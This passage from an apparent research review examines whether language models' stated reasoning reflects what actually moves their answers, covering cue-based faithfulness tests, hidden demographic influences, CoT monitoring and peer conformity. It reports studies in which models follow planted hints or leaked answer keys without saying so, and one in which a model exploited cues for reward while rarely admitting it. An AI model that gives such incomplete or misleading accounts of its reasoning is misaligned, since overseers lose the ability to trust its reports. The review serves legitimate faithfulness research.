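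Even on the exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to express doubt when it really was less certain, although not reliably at the moment its confidence changed. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts occurred at a rate of 2.0% per step in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others.

A probe applied partway through the text can also detect the name the model is about to write instead of its final answer, because the activations just before any name must contain what the model needs to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a similar probe identified the final answer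 only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The final answer became readable mostly just before the model wrote it.

They found the reverse with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and type of probe had all changed, so they could not say why. The result fits the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions. Opinion researchers would still need to check whether a probe is picking up the next candidate instead of the final answer. A model about to write "many neighbours oppose the flats" might look as if it had settled on "oppose" when its label was going to be "support".

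### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

If the reasoning does affect the answer, a reader may still not be able to tell which part of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step by having the model continue from the same point many times. If V(s) is the probability of reaching the original final answer from the text so far, *s*, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step *a*, the step's effect is

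A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at each step and called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, two sentences that look equally important on the page had different effects. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

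The researchers then asked language models to judge which steps in mathematical reasoning mattered. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test did, so a judge had to find rare cases to score well. Because the measured effects are estimates, even a perfect judge could score only about .6. The best untrained judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the achievable maximum. Models trained for this task scored .28 to .30 when the final answer was wrong, but only .065 to .10 when it was right.

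People may not be much better at identifying which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones. In Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), participants who tried were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On questions with high agreement, the majority answer was right 42% of the time. A researcher who tries to pick out the decisive argument in a simulated homeowner's paragraph could easily pick the wrong one.

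A reasoning step with no measured effect may still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a logic problem that a strong model can solve by continuing from any point in its reasoning. Each step may be necessary, but none raises the probability of the answer, because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway.

### What does this imply for opinions?

Whether a model settles on an answer before it reasons probably depends more on how strongly it favours one answer at the start than on whether the question needs calculation. A question about affordable flats needs no calculation, but it is contested, so the model may not strongly favour any answer at first. The acceptability task that Cox and colleagues used seems to suggest that models settle early whenever no calculation is needed, as they do with questions of recall, since the probe was almost perfect and deleting the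 reasoning changed at most 2% of answers. But that task included behaviour such as "keeping things clean", which few people would object to, and the deletion test used only questions where the model had given the accepted answer.

Other results suggest that written reasons can affect the answers to such questions. In the housing experiment, reasoning first changed between a fifth and a third of the answers. Du and colleagues also had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, judge 100 descriptions of personal conflicts. In 58% of its responses, at least one reasoning step clearly changed the probability of the verdict. That share fell to 15% when the prompt contained a cue suggesting a verdict, which the model adopted 95% of the time. Most people agreed that the author of each description was in the wrong, so the share might differ for a divisive question.

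The response format may also affect when a decision forms. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly at the end of the prompt (AUC .997). When it reasoned first, the decision was hard to read for most of the text and became clear only near the end (AUC .976). So evidence that a model decides early when it answers directly doesn't show that it also does so when it reasons first.

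No published study seems to have probed a model just before it reasons about a contested opinion and then compared the probe's reading with the belief the model reports. The closest study is *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026), which covers 220 contested questions on subjects such as public policy and moral dilemmas. The researchers first made each model choose a side, then asked it to argue for a given side or to advise a user who leaned one way. They turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the study can't show whether reasoning would have changed the models' opinions.

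It does show that a probe can read a model's opinion even when that opinion doesn't determine what the model writes. On public policy, Ministral 14B followed the user's leaning almost perfectly, but a probe could identify the side the model chose for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. When a user asked for help thinking through a question, steering against the model's own side reversed which side the replies favored in two of the three models tested. When the prompt asked for an argument for one side, the same steering had almost no effect. In a persona study, a probe might therefore read the model's own opinion and miss the one the model is about to give for the homeowner.

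Even a probe that reads the right opinion can only detect a leaning, because the activations at the end of a prompt are the same every time the model receives that prompt. Runs differ only later, when the model samples its words. In the earlier example, the homeowner's probability of "support" was .69 before the first word, .9 after a paragraph about rents and .2 after one about traffic. A perfect probe would report a leaning towards "support" in every run, including those where a paragraph about traffic then makes that answer unlikely.

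Now suppose the homeowner writes about traffic in every run. The probability of "support" is then .2 from the start and stays there as the paragraph is written. A probe trained on reasoning-first answers could predict "oppose" before the first word, but the model might have answered "support" without the paragraph. So predicting an answer early does not show that the model would have reached it without the reasoning. This may be what happened with Gemma in the housing experiment, where every change went in the same direction, but nobody has tested it.

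A good enough argument can also change an answer that a model strongly leans toward. Deleting the reasoning changed at most 14% of the answers about anachronisms, but reasoning for the opposite side changed more than half. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still change them.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found signs of the same thing without inserting any text. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it nearly always answered "walk", which leaves the car at home. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, reported a leaning towards "walk" just before the recommendation in five of six runs where Qwen went on to answer "drive". On unrelated prompts, the second model reported "walk" only 17% of the time. Six runs are too few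 to establish much, but nine of the ten correct answers in the study came with reasoning mode on, so the extra reasoning may have overturned the first leaning.

These probes mostly predict which of two sides the model will take, whereas the housing survey used four levels of support. Nearly all of Gemma's changes were by one level, and some may have been from strong to mild support. In those cases, the side could have been settled before the model wrote anything, and the reasons could have changed only the strength of its support. A yes-or-no probe would then predict the side correctly but miss the change.

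## Do the stated reasons report what moved the answer?

Stated reasons usually report only some of what moved an answer. How much they leave out depends on the model, the kind of influence and what a researcher counts as reporting it. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought (244 of 1,000) treat it as a way to interpret the model.

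Researchers test a model's stated reasons by changing part of the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasons account for the difference. They can do this even if the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything.

### Planting a cue

The most common method is the cue test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
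3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how often the reasons in those cases acknowledge the cue.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = (answers that moved to the cued option, with reasons that acknowledge the cue) / (all answers that moved to the cued option)

If a cue changes 200 answers and the stated reasons acknowledge it in 50 of those cases, then what most papers call the faithfulness rate is 25%.

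Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a supposed expert's suggestion or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. Chen and colleagues also found that a model that had learned to exploit cues for reward through reinforcement learning acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

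### Who decides what counts as a mention?

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 exam questions, and each cue pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably score higher.

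DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The results depend heavily on the definition. Young also scored the same texts by searching for key phrases and passing only the texts without a match to a panel of three language models. With this method, the average rose to 82.6% and the order of the cues changed.

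| What the cue said | Cases | Claude as judge | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

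The professor's cue is the best reported under the key-phrase search, which accepted any text that referred to the professor's belief. It is among the worst reported under the other method, in which Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on that belief. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as their own conclusion. The two cues at the top of the table are the closest to an opinion simulation, where agents see their own earlier answers and other people's views.

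Judges in other studies apply different criteria. The judge in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) looks for "any reference to a professor, academic authority, or Stanford affiliation". The judge in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) must distinguish a cue that influenced the answer from one that the model noted only while checking an answer it had already reached.

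Suppose the simulated homeowner writes, "Most of my neighbours are against the flats, but what worries me is the traffic." This acknowledges the neighbours under the loose rule, but probably not under the strict rule, since it gives traffic as the reason. If the neighbours' opposition did change the answer, the sentence denies that influence, yet it would count as a faithful report under the loose rule.

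### Which cases does the rate miss?

Answers can also move towards a cue by chance. Suppose a cue moves 200 answers in an opinion survey, and another 100 move the same way by chance between runs. Reasons that acknowledged the cue whenever it changed the answer, and only then, would score only 200/300 = 67%. Young limited this problem by having the model choose the most likely token at each step, but opinion studies usually sample their answers, so they need repeated runs without the cue to estimate how many answers move by chance.

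The rate also excludes every case where the answer stayed the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many of them did not mention the cue in those cases either. Omitting the cue matters less when it had no effect, but a cue can make a model less sure of its answer without changing it, and the test would not detect that.

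Newer models pose a different problem because they seldom follow cues on exam questions, which leaves few changed answers to count. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 rarely follows such cues, in a passage that the LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on* quotes and, as its title suggests, disputes. Cues may change more answers on opinion questions, because a model can't stick to a known right answer about affordable flats as it can in chemistry.

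*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked GPT-OSS 120B for arguments to use at a town hall. When the user's message or a tool's output stated the user's politics outright, the model's reasoning mentioned them and included an intention to act on them. When a cue about the user's politics reached the model in another way, the reply still took the cued side, but the reasoning did not mention tailoring the answer. The reply switched sides when a conservative cue replaced a progressive one, again with no mention of tailoring.

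Without a cue, the model refused to answer. The usual comparison of answers with and without a cue would therefore have compared an opinion with a refusal, and we would have learned little about what moved the opinion. Comparing answers under two opposite cues avoids this problem, and opinion researchers could do the same. This is a single selected example, so it shows that a model can tailor its answer to a cue without saying so, but we can't tell from it how often that happens.

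### What the model writes for itself and what it writes for the reader

A reasoning model's thinking text and final answer can differ in what they acknowledge. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched each separately for cue-related keywords, using the same 12 models and 10,506 answers that matched a misleading cue.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and final answer | 32.4% |
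| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Models differed widely in how often they used the keywords in the thinking text but not in the final answer. GPT-OSS 120B did so in 93.0% of cases, and none of its 819 final answers contained the keywords. Qwen3.5-27B did so in only 19.6% of cases. Models mentioned the professor's cue in both texts in 58.8% of cases, more often than any other cue.

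The reasoning field is part of the visible answer, so a researcher who can't see the raw thinking text may be reading something less informative than that text.

These figures probably overstate the gap. The keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of tokens of thinking for reasons unrelated to the cue. The models were also asked to select one option, so a single-letter final answer would have counted as leaving out the cue. A reasoning field is an explicit request for reasons and gives the model room to state them. These data don't show whether models mention more of what they wrote in the thinking text when given this field.

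### Searching for influences that nobody planted

A cue test finds only the influences that the researcher thought to plant. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched ordinary prompts instead. Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. The search has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and lists features that might affect the decision. It does not see any decisions.
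2. For each feature, a language model writes two versions of each application that differ only in that feature.
3. The tested model decides on both versions. McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different decisions, checks whether one version wins more often than chance would allow.
4. Another model reads the reasons in those pairs. If no more than 30% of the pairs cite the feature as a reason, it counts as an unmentioned influence.

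In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more applications when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. In one pair, it rejected an applicant, and its stated reason was the debt-to-income ratio. It approved the same applicant with a different religion, and its stated reason was that other strengths outweighed the same ratio. Its stated reasons mentioned religion in 12.4% of the pairs with different decisions.

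Some of those omissions may be accurate, because religion may not have affected every pair with different decisions. The size of the effect and its significance level (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷) imply about 355 such pairs, roughly 224 in favour of the minority applicant and 131 the other way. If the 131 are due to chance, about as many of the 224 are too. That leaves 93 decisions that religion changed, or 26% of the 355. A model that disclosed the influence in all 93 cases, and only those, would still fall under the 30% threshold and be classed as not disclosing it. But Claude's figure was less than half of 26%, so its reasons probably did leave out real influences.

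Across the three tasks, every gender effect that the stated reasons left out favoured women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. These effects were small, from 1.5 to 6 points. The search also found effects of features that earlier audits had not covered, such as a formal tone in loan applications and, for one model, a job applicant's Spanish. In a persona study, gender, ethnicity and religion are supposed to affect the answers, so an effect missing from the reasons doesn't mean the simulation failed. But a researcher who reads the reasons to learn why the persona holds its opinion will miss that effect.

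Of the 30 features that counted as unmentioned influences in the other six models, 27 did not count for Grok 4.1 Fast. Seventeen of them had no statistically significant effect on its decisions, and its responses mentioned the other 10. One race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Some of Grok's responses mentioned the feature only to call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a feature could affect Grok's decisions, be dismissed as irrelevant, and still not count as an unmentioned influence.

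The researchers tested the search by telling Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The search detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly ignored all the open ones. But it relies on a language model to propose the features, so it can't find an influence that the model doesn't propose.

### Comparing what mattered with what the reasons cite

The tests so far check whether the reasons mention one particular influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares all the main parts of a question at once. It opens with an example, based on work by Turpin and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in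 most cases and never cited gender.

The main test used questions like this one. A rich man and a low-income man are helping with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. Who is generally incompetent? The possible answers are the rich man, the low-income man and "undetermined".

A second language model first lists the concepts in the question: the tasks the men were doing, the event they had signed up for, and their wealth. It then rewrites the question with one concept removed or swapped between the men. The tested model reasons and answers 50 times for each version. If p(y) is the probability of answer *y* to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the change, the concept's measured effect is

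CE = average over the changed versions of Σ_y p′(y) · ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

This is 0 if the change makes no difference. Suppose a model answers "undetermined" 95% of the time and picks one of the men 5% of the time. If removing their wealth changes both to 50%, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.83.

The implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the measured and implied effects across the concepts, so it is high if the explanations mainly cite the concepts that most affected the answer.

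| | GPT-3.5: CE | EE | GPT-4o: CE | EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE | EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Event | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | -0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o always cited the men's tasks, which barely affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. The plain correlation between how often it cited each of the three concepts and how much that concept affected its answers is -0.50. Matton and colleagues report -0.34 because their statistical model also uses data from the other questions, which makes estimates from so few concepts less erratic. The estimate is still very uncertain, with a 90% interval from -0.92 to 0.28.

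All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth seems to have triggered a caution that the models had learned in safety training. Ambiguity was a sensible reason to answer "undetermined", but the GPT models' explanation left out the effect of mentioning wealth.

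Over 30 questions, most of them subjective, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Five of the questions had a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car when one driver "stayed in the driver's seat". All three models scored 0.95 on these, so their scores on the other 25 alone would be lower than their overall scores. Five questions are a small sample, but this comparison is the most direct evidence that reasons are less faithful on subjective questions.

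However, a correct answer does not by itself make the reasons faithful. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were only 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 for the same models in the same order. One fact settles the car question, so any sensible explanation would cite it, but a medical case has many relevant facts, and an explanation can easily stress the wrong ones. Questions about affordable flats are like the medical cases, since several considerations bear on the answer and no single one settles it.

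The medical scores may also be too low. When Matton and colleagues removed the statement that a patient was anorexic, a model could still infer it from her refusal to eat, so the measured effect was small even if the diagnosis mattered. Similarly, if a researcher deletes the homeowner's party from a persona, the model may still guess it from her age, religion and state.

Explanations can also score high while omitting something that affected the answer. In one of the five clear questions, the race of the two people had a measured effect of 0.20 on GPT-3.5's answers, but its explanations never cited race. They still scored 0.94, because what the people were doing had a larger effect and the explanations always cited that. The score is a correlation, so explanations can score high by getting the order of importance roughly right.

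### Do the reasons help predict other answers?

Reasons that describe how a model decides should help a reader predict what it would answer if the facts changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They wanted a test that would keep working as planted cues stop changing models' answers.

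The questions came from seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. Another language model, the predictor, then sees a second patient who differs in one or two features and guesses what the first model will decide. It guesses once with the explanation and once without, although it always sees the original question and answer. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

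normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 8 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 27%.

Explanations helped predictors anticipate the answers of all 18 models. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The result held when predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Random variation in the models' answers makes some mistakes unavoidable, but it does not account for most of those that remained. For Qwen3-32B, perfect knowledge of its most likely answers would have given a normalised gain of 77.8%, while its explanations gave 35.6%.

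In about 6% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, sparing the women again. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

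Moral dilemmas, the dataset closest to opinion questions, had the lowest normalised gain of the seven, at 6.0%, while diabetes had the highest, at 42.8%. The evidence that explanations improve predictions is therefore weakest for the kind of question that matters most to opinion researchers. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse.

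An explanation might help because it is a sensible argument for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decisions that other models' explanations lack. But the replacement explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain (31.2% compared with 34.2% for the Qwen models, for example). Another capable model could therefore provide most of what a reader learns from a model's reasons, given only the question and the answer.

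### True but incomplete

The same stated reasons can do well on the prediction test and fail the cue test. Suppose the homeowner's reasons mention only traffic, but both the traffic and the neighbours' opposition affected her answer. A researcher writes ten variants of the prompt. Nine change the traffic, the rents or her tenure, and one removes the neighbours. A predictor gets six of the ten new answers right without the reasons and nine with them, missing only the one about the neighbours. The normalised gain is high, at (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 75%, but the same reasons score zero on a cue test that uses the neighbours as the cue.

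Both results are correct, because the text is accurate about traffic but omits the neighbours. The opposite can also happen. "I oppose the flats because my neighbours do" passes the cue test but doesn't help anyone predict what she would say if the flats were two miles away.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the cue test often labels a text unfaithful when it is only incomplete. Texts that failed the test were frequently faithful by other measures, and models mentioned the cues more often when they could write more. In some cases, a cue also influenced the answer through the text even though the text never mentioned it, as with the homeowner's paragraph about traffic in the earlier example.

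*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined texts in which a reasoning model, R1-14B, followed a misleading cue without mentioning it. The wrong answer typically became the more likely one about a third of the way through the text if the cue was false evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through if the cue simply named an answer. False evidence thus seems to skew the argument from early on. The later shift, when the cue named an answer, is harder to interpret because models often commit to an answer late anyway, and the study had no matching texts without a cue for comparison.

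A model's reasoning can stay nearly the same when its answer changes. According to *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when models reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their step-by-step reasoning was almost as similar (96%) as between two runs with the same conclusion. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. If nearly the same paragraph can precede both "support" and "oppose", readers can't use it to tell why the model chose one over the other, even if every sentence in it is true.

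How serious an omission is also depends on how hard the influence is to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that reasoning can be informative even when it isn't fully faithful. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a study of models that used clues to answer questions they could not otherwise have answered. When a clue was complicated enough that a model needed its chain of thought to use it, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this.

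METR's finding is reassuring for anyone who monitors models for elaborate schemes, but less so for opinion research. A model can lean towards the view of a professor, a party or a neighbour without any intermediate steps. That influence need not appear in the stated reasons, and the finding gives no reason to expect it there.

### Can training or instructions make reasons more faithful?

Training can make models much better at revealing the influence of planted cues in their stated reasons. Hase and Potts trained a model to write reasons from which a second model could accurately predict how the first would have answered without the cue. On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

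In one example, Hase and Potts asked GPT-OSS 120B for its moral opinion on whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt included the cue "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model noted that the user thought the answer was no, called the matter minor and answered "no". After training, it called her behaviour inconsiderate and wrote that it would normally answer "yes" but was adjusting its response to the user's view. The earlier text mentions the user's opinion but gives a different reason for the answer, so a loose judge would have passed it, although Hase and Potts describe it as silent about that opinion.

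Instructions worked less well than training. Hase and Potts tried asking a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason exhaustively, giving it a definition of faithfulness, and describing the test it would face. Describing the test helped most, but training still scored 25 points higher on a 100-point scale that combines detected influences with avoided false alarms. Raising GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning effort did not reliably help. Matton and colleagues asked models to give unbiased answers and avoid stereotypes. This barely changed the faithfulness scores of GPT-4o and Claude, but GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

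The benefits of training were also narrow. They carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but hardly at all to cues against one, where the score rose only from 53 to 57. Training on cues also did not help readers predict how the model would respond to other changes in a question. When Hase and Potts trained for that directly, predictions improved by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasons becoming more informative.

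That last result points to a risk for opinion research. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Training can do this by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it. In a simulation, changing the behaviour would alter the opinions the researcher wants to explain. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with the user.

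## Does reasoning first change how agents respond to one another?

Reasoning first usually makes a model less likely to give up a correct answer when its peers agree on a wrong one. On many questions, it also makes the model less likely to accept a correct answer from its peers. Groups of reasoning agents can still agree more often than other groups, because agents that reason alike may reach the same answer without influencing one another. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, so it supports only limited conclusions about opinions.

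### Asch's experiment with a model as the subject

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them on about 32% of those trials. When one of the others gave the correct answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

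Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a version of this experiment on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question alone. Only questions it gets right go further.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees the same question along with the answers of seven "participants", who all give the same wrong letter and no reasons.
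3. The model answers again. If it picks the participants' letter, it has conformed.

The participants are lines of text in the prompt, so the experimenters control exactly what they say. Across nine tasks, from comparing lines to logic puzzles, models conformed in 13.3% of trials when they gave only an answer and in 6.7% when the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning and end with the answer. Models could still state their answer earlier as well, so some replies may not have put all the reasoning before the answer.

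Reasoning also removed most of the effect of shared group identity. In some trials, the prompt described the model as a member of a group, such as AI systems, its own model family or an arbitrary "Group Blue", and labelled each participant as a member of the same group or a different one.

| Who gives the wrong answer | Conformity, answer only | Conformity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without a group | 13.3% | 6.7% |
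| The model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

With reasoning, neither group's average differed significantly from the rate for participants without a group, although small effects remained for the arbitrary colour groups. This is an improvement if the aim is correct answers, but it could make a simulation of people less realistic, because people do listen more to their own side. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people conformed to their own group 58% of the time and to another group 8% of the time. Adding a reasoning field to a simulation of party loyalty might therefore weaken the effect under study.

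Reasoning may also change how agents respond to a divided group. When the two smallest models gave only an answer, they chose the wrong answer in 25.2% of trials if two of the seven participants were right, 15.2% if three were right and 3.5% if four were right. When they reasoned first, the rates fell much more gradually, from 13.7% to 11.5% to 9.9%. Reasoning therefore made these two models more likely to choose the wrong answer when most participants were right. It seems to have replaced something like a majority rule with something closer to DeGroot's weighted average, though two models are too few to rely on.

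### Do reasoning models still accept a correct answer?

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured two rates in 23 open models, because a model that ignores its peers avoids copying their mistakes but also can't learn from them. Resistance is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers all give the correct answer.

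The researchers tested five prompts that were meant to reduce conformity without asking for written reasoning. Whenever one of these clearly raised resistance, it also clearly lowered receptivity. On general exam questions, for example, a prompt to reflect on the answer raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. The effect of reasoning first depended on the questions.

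| Questions | Change in resistance | Change in receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions that a model can work out, such as mathematics | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Exam questions that rely on recall | +0.9 | -1.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.7 | -10.0 |
| Short factual questions | +5.9 | -7.3 |

The changes on recall questions were too small to distinguish from zero. On the last two sets, reasoning made models less likely to change their answers in response to their peers, whether those peers were right or wrong.

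*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found the same trade-off with a different design. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. When all six peers were wrong, models abandoned a correct answer 63.9% of the time without reasoning and 36.5% of the time with it. But reasoning made models less likely to correct a wrong answer, both when all six peers gave the right one and when only three did.

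This appears to conflict with the 9.6-point rise in receptivity on questions that a model can work out. The difference may come from when the models reasoned. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models reasoned both before and after seeing their peers' responses, so they had reached any wrong first answer despite reasoning. That first reasoning also stayed in the conversation, where it could keep supporting the answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, the model gave its first answer immediately and reasoned only after seeing its peers' responses. It could then solve the problem by itself and still be counted as accepting the peers' answer. Hussain and Nielbo did not test how often models corrected themselves by reasoning without peers, so the rise does not show that reasoning made models more open to others.

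Nobody can derive the correct opinion about affordable flats, so the rows of the table where a model could not derive the answer are probably the better guide to opinions. In those rows, reasoning either made little difference or made models less likely to change their answers. In DeGroot's formula, the second effect would be a larger weight on the agent's own opinion.

Opinion questions also differ in having more than one acceptable answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) come closest to testing such questions in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked six leading models to fill a gap in a sentence, such as the "____ destruction of the rainforest", 100 times each. They then offered each model a choice that included two of the words it had often written, and told it that other participants had all chosen the one it was less likely to choose.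 The share of answers using that word rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 points with ten. When the participants chose a word with a very different meaning, the share hardly changed.

These shifts are much larger than 13.3%. The measures are not equivalent, but conformity may well be higher when several answers seem reasonable. The experiment did not compare responses with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning mode cannot be switched off, moved by 33 points with ten participants, the smallest shift of the six. Having a reasoning mode evidently does not prevent such shifts, although the model may have skipped the chain of thought on such a simple question.

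### What could a small difference add up to?

Agents in a simulation read their neighbours' views many times, so a difference of a few percentage points per exposure might grow. As an illustration, suppose that each exposure converts an agent with probability *p*. After *n* exposures, the share of agents that have converted is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Exposures | Converted if p = 13.3% | Converted if p = 6.7% | Difference, in points |
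|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% | 7 |
| 5 | 51% | 29% | 22 |
| 10 | 76% | 50% | 26 |
| 30 | 99% | 88% | 11 |

After ten exposures, 76% of the agents that answer directly would have converted, compared with 50% of those that reason first. After 30, most agents in both groups would have converted. On these assumptions, reasoning mainly delays conversion, so a researcher who stopped the simulation at round 10 would see a much larger effect of reasoning than one who ran it to the end.

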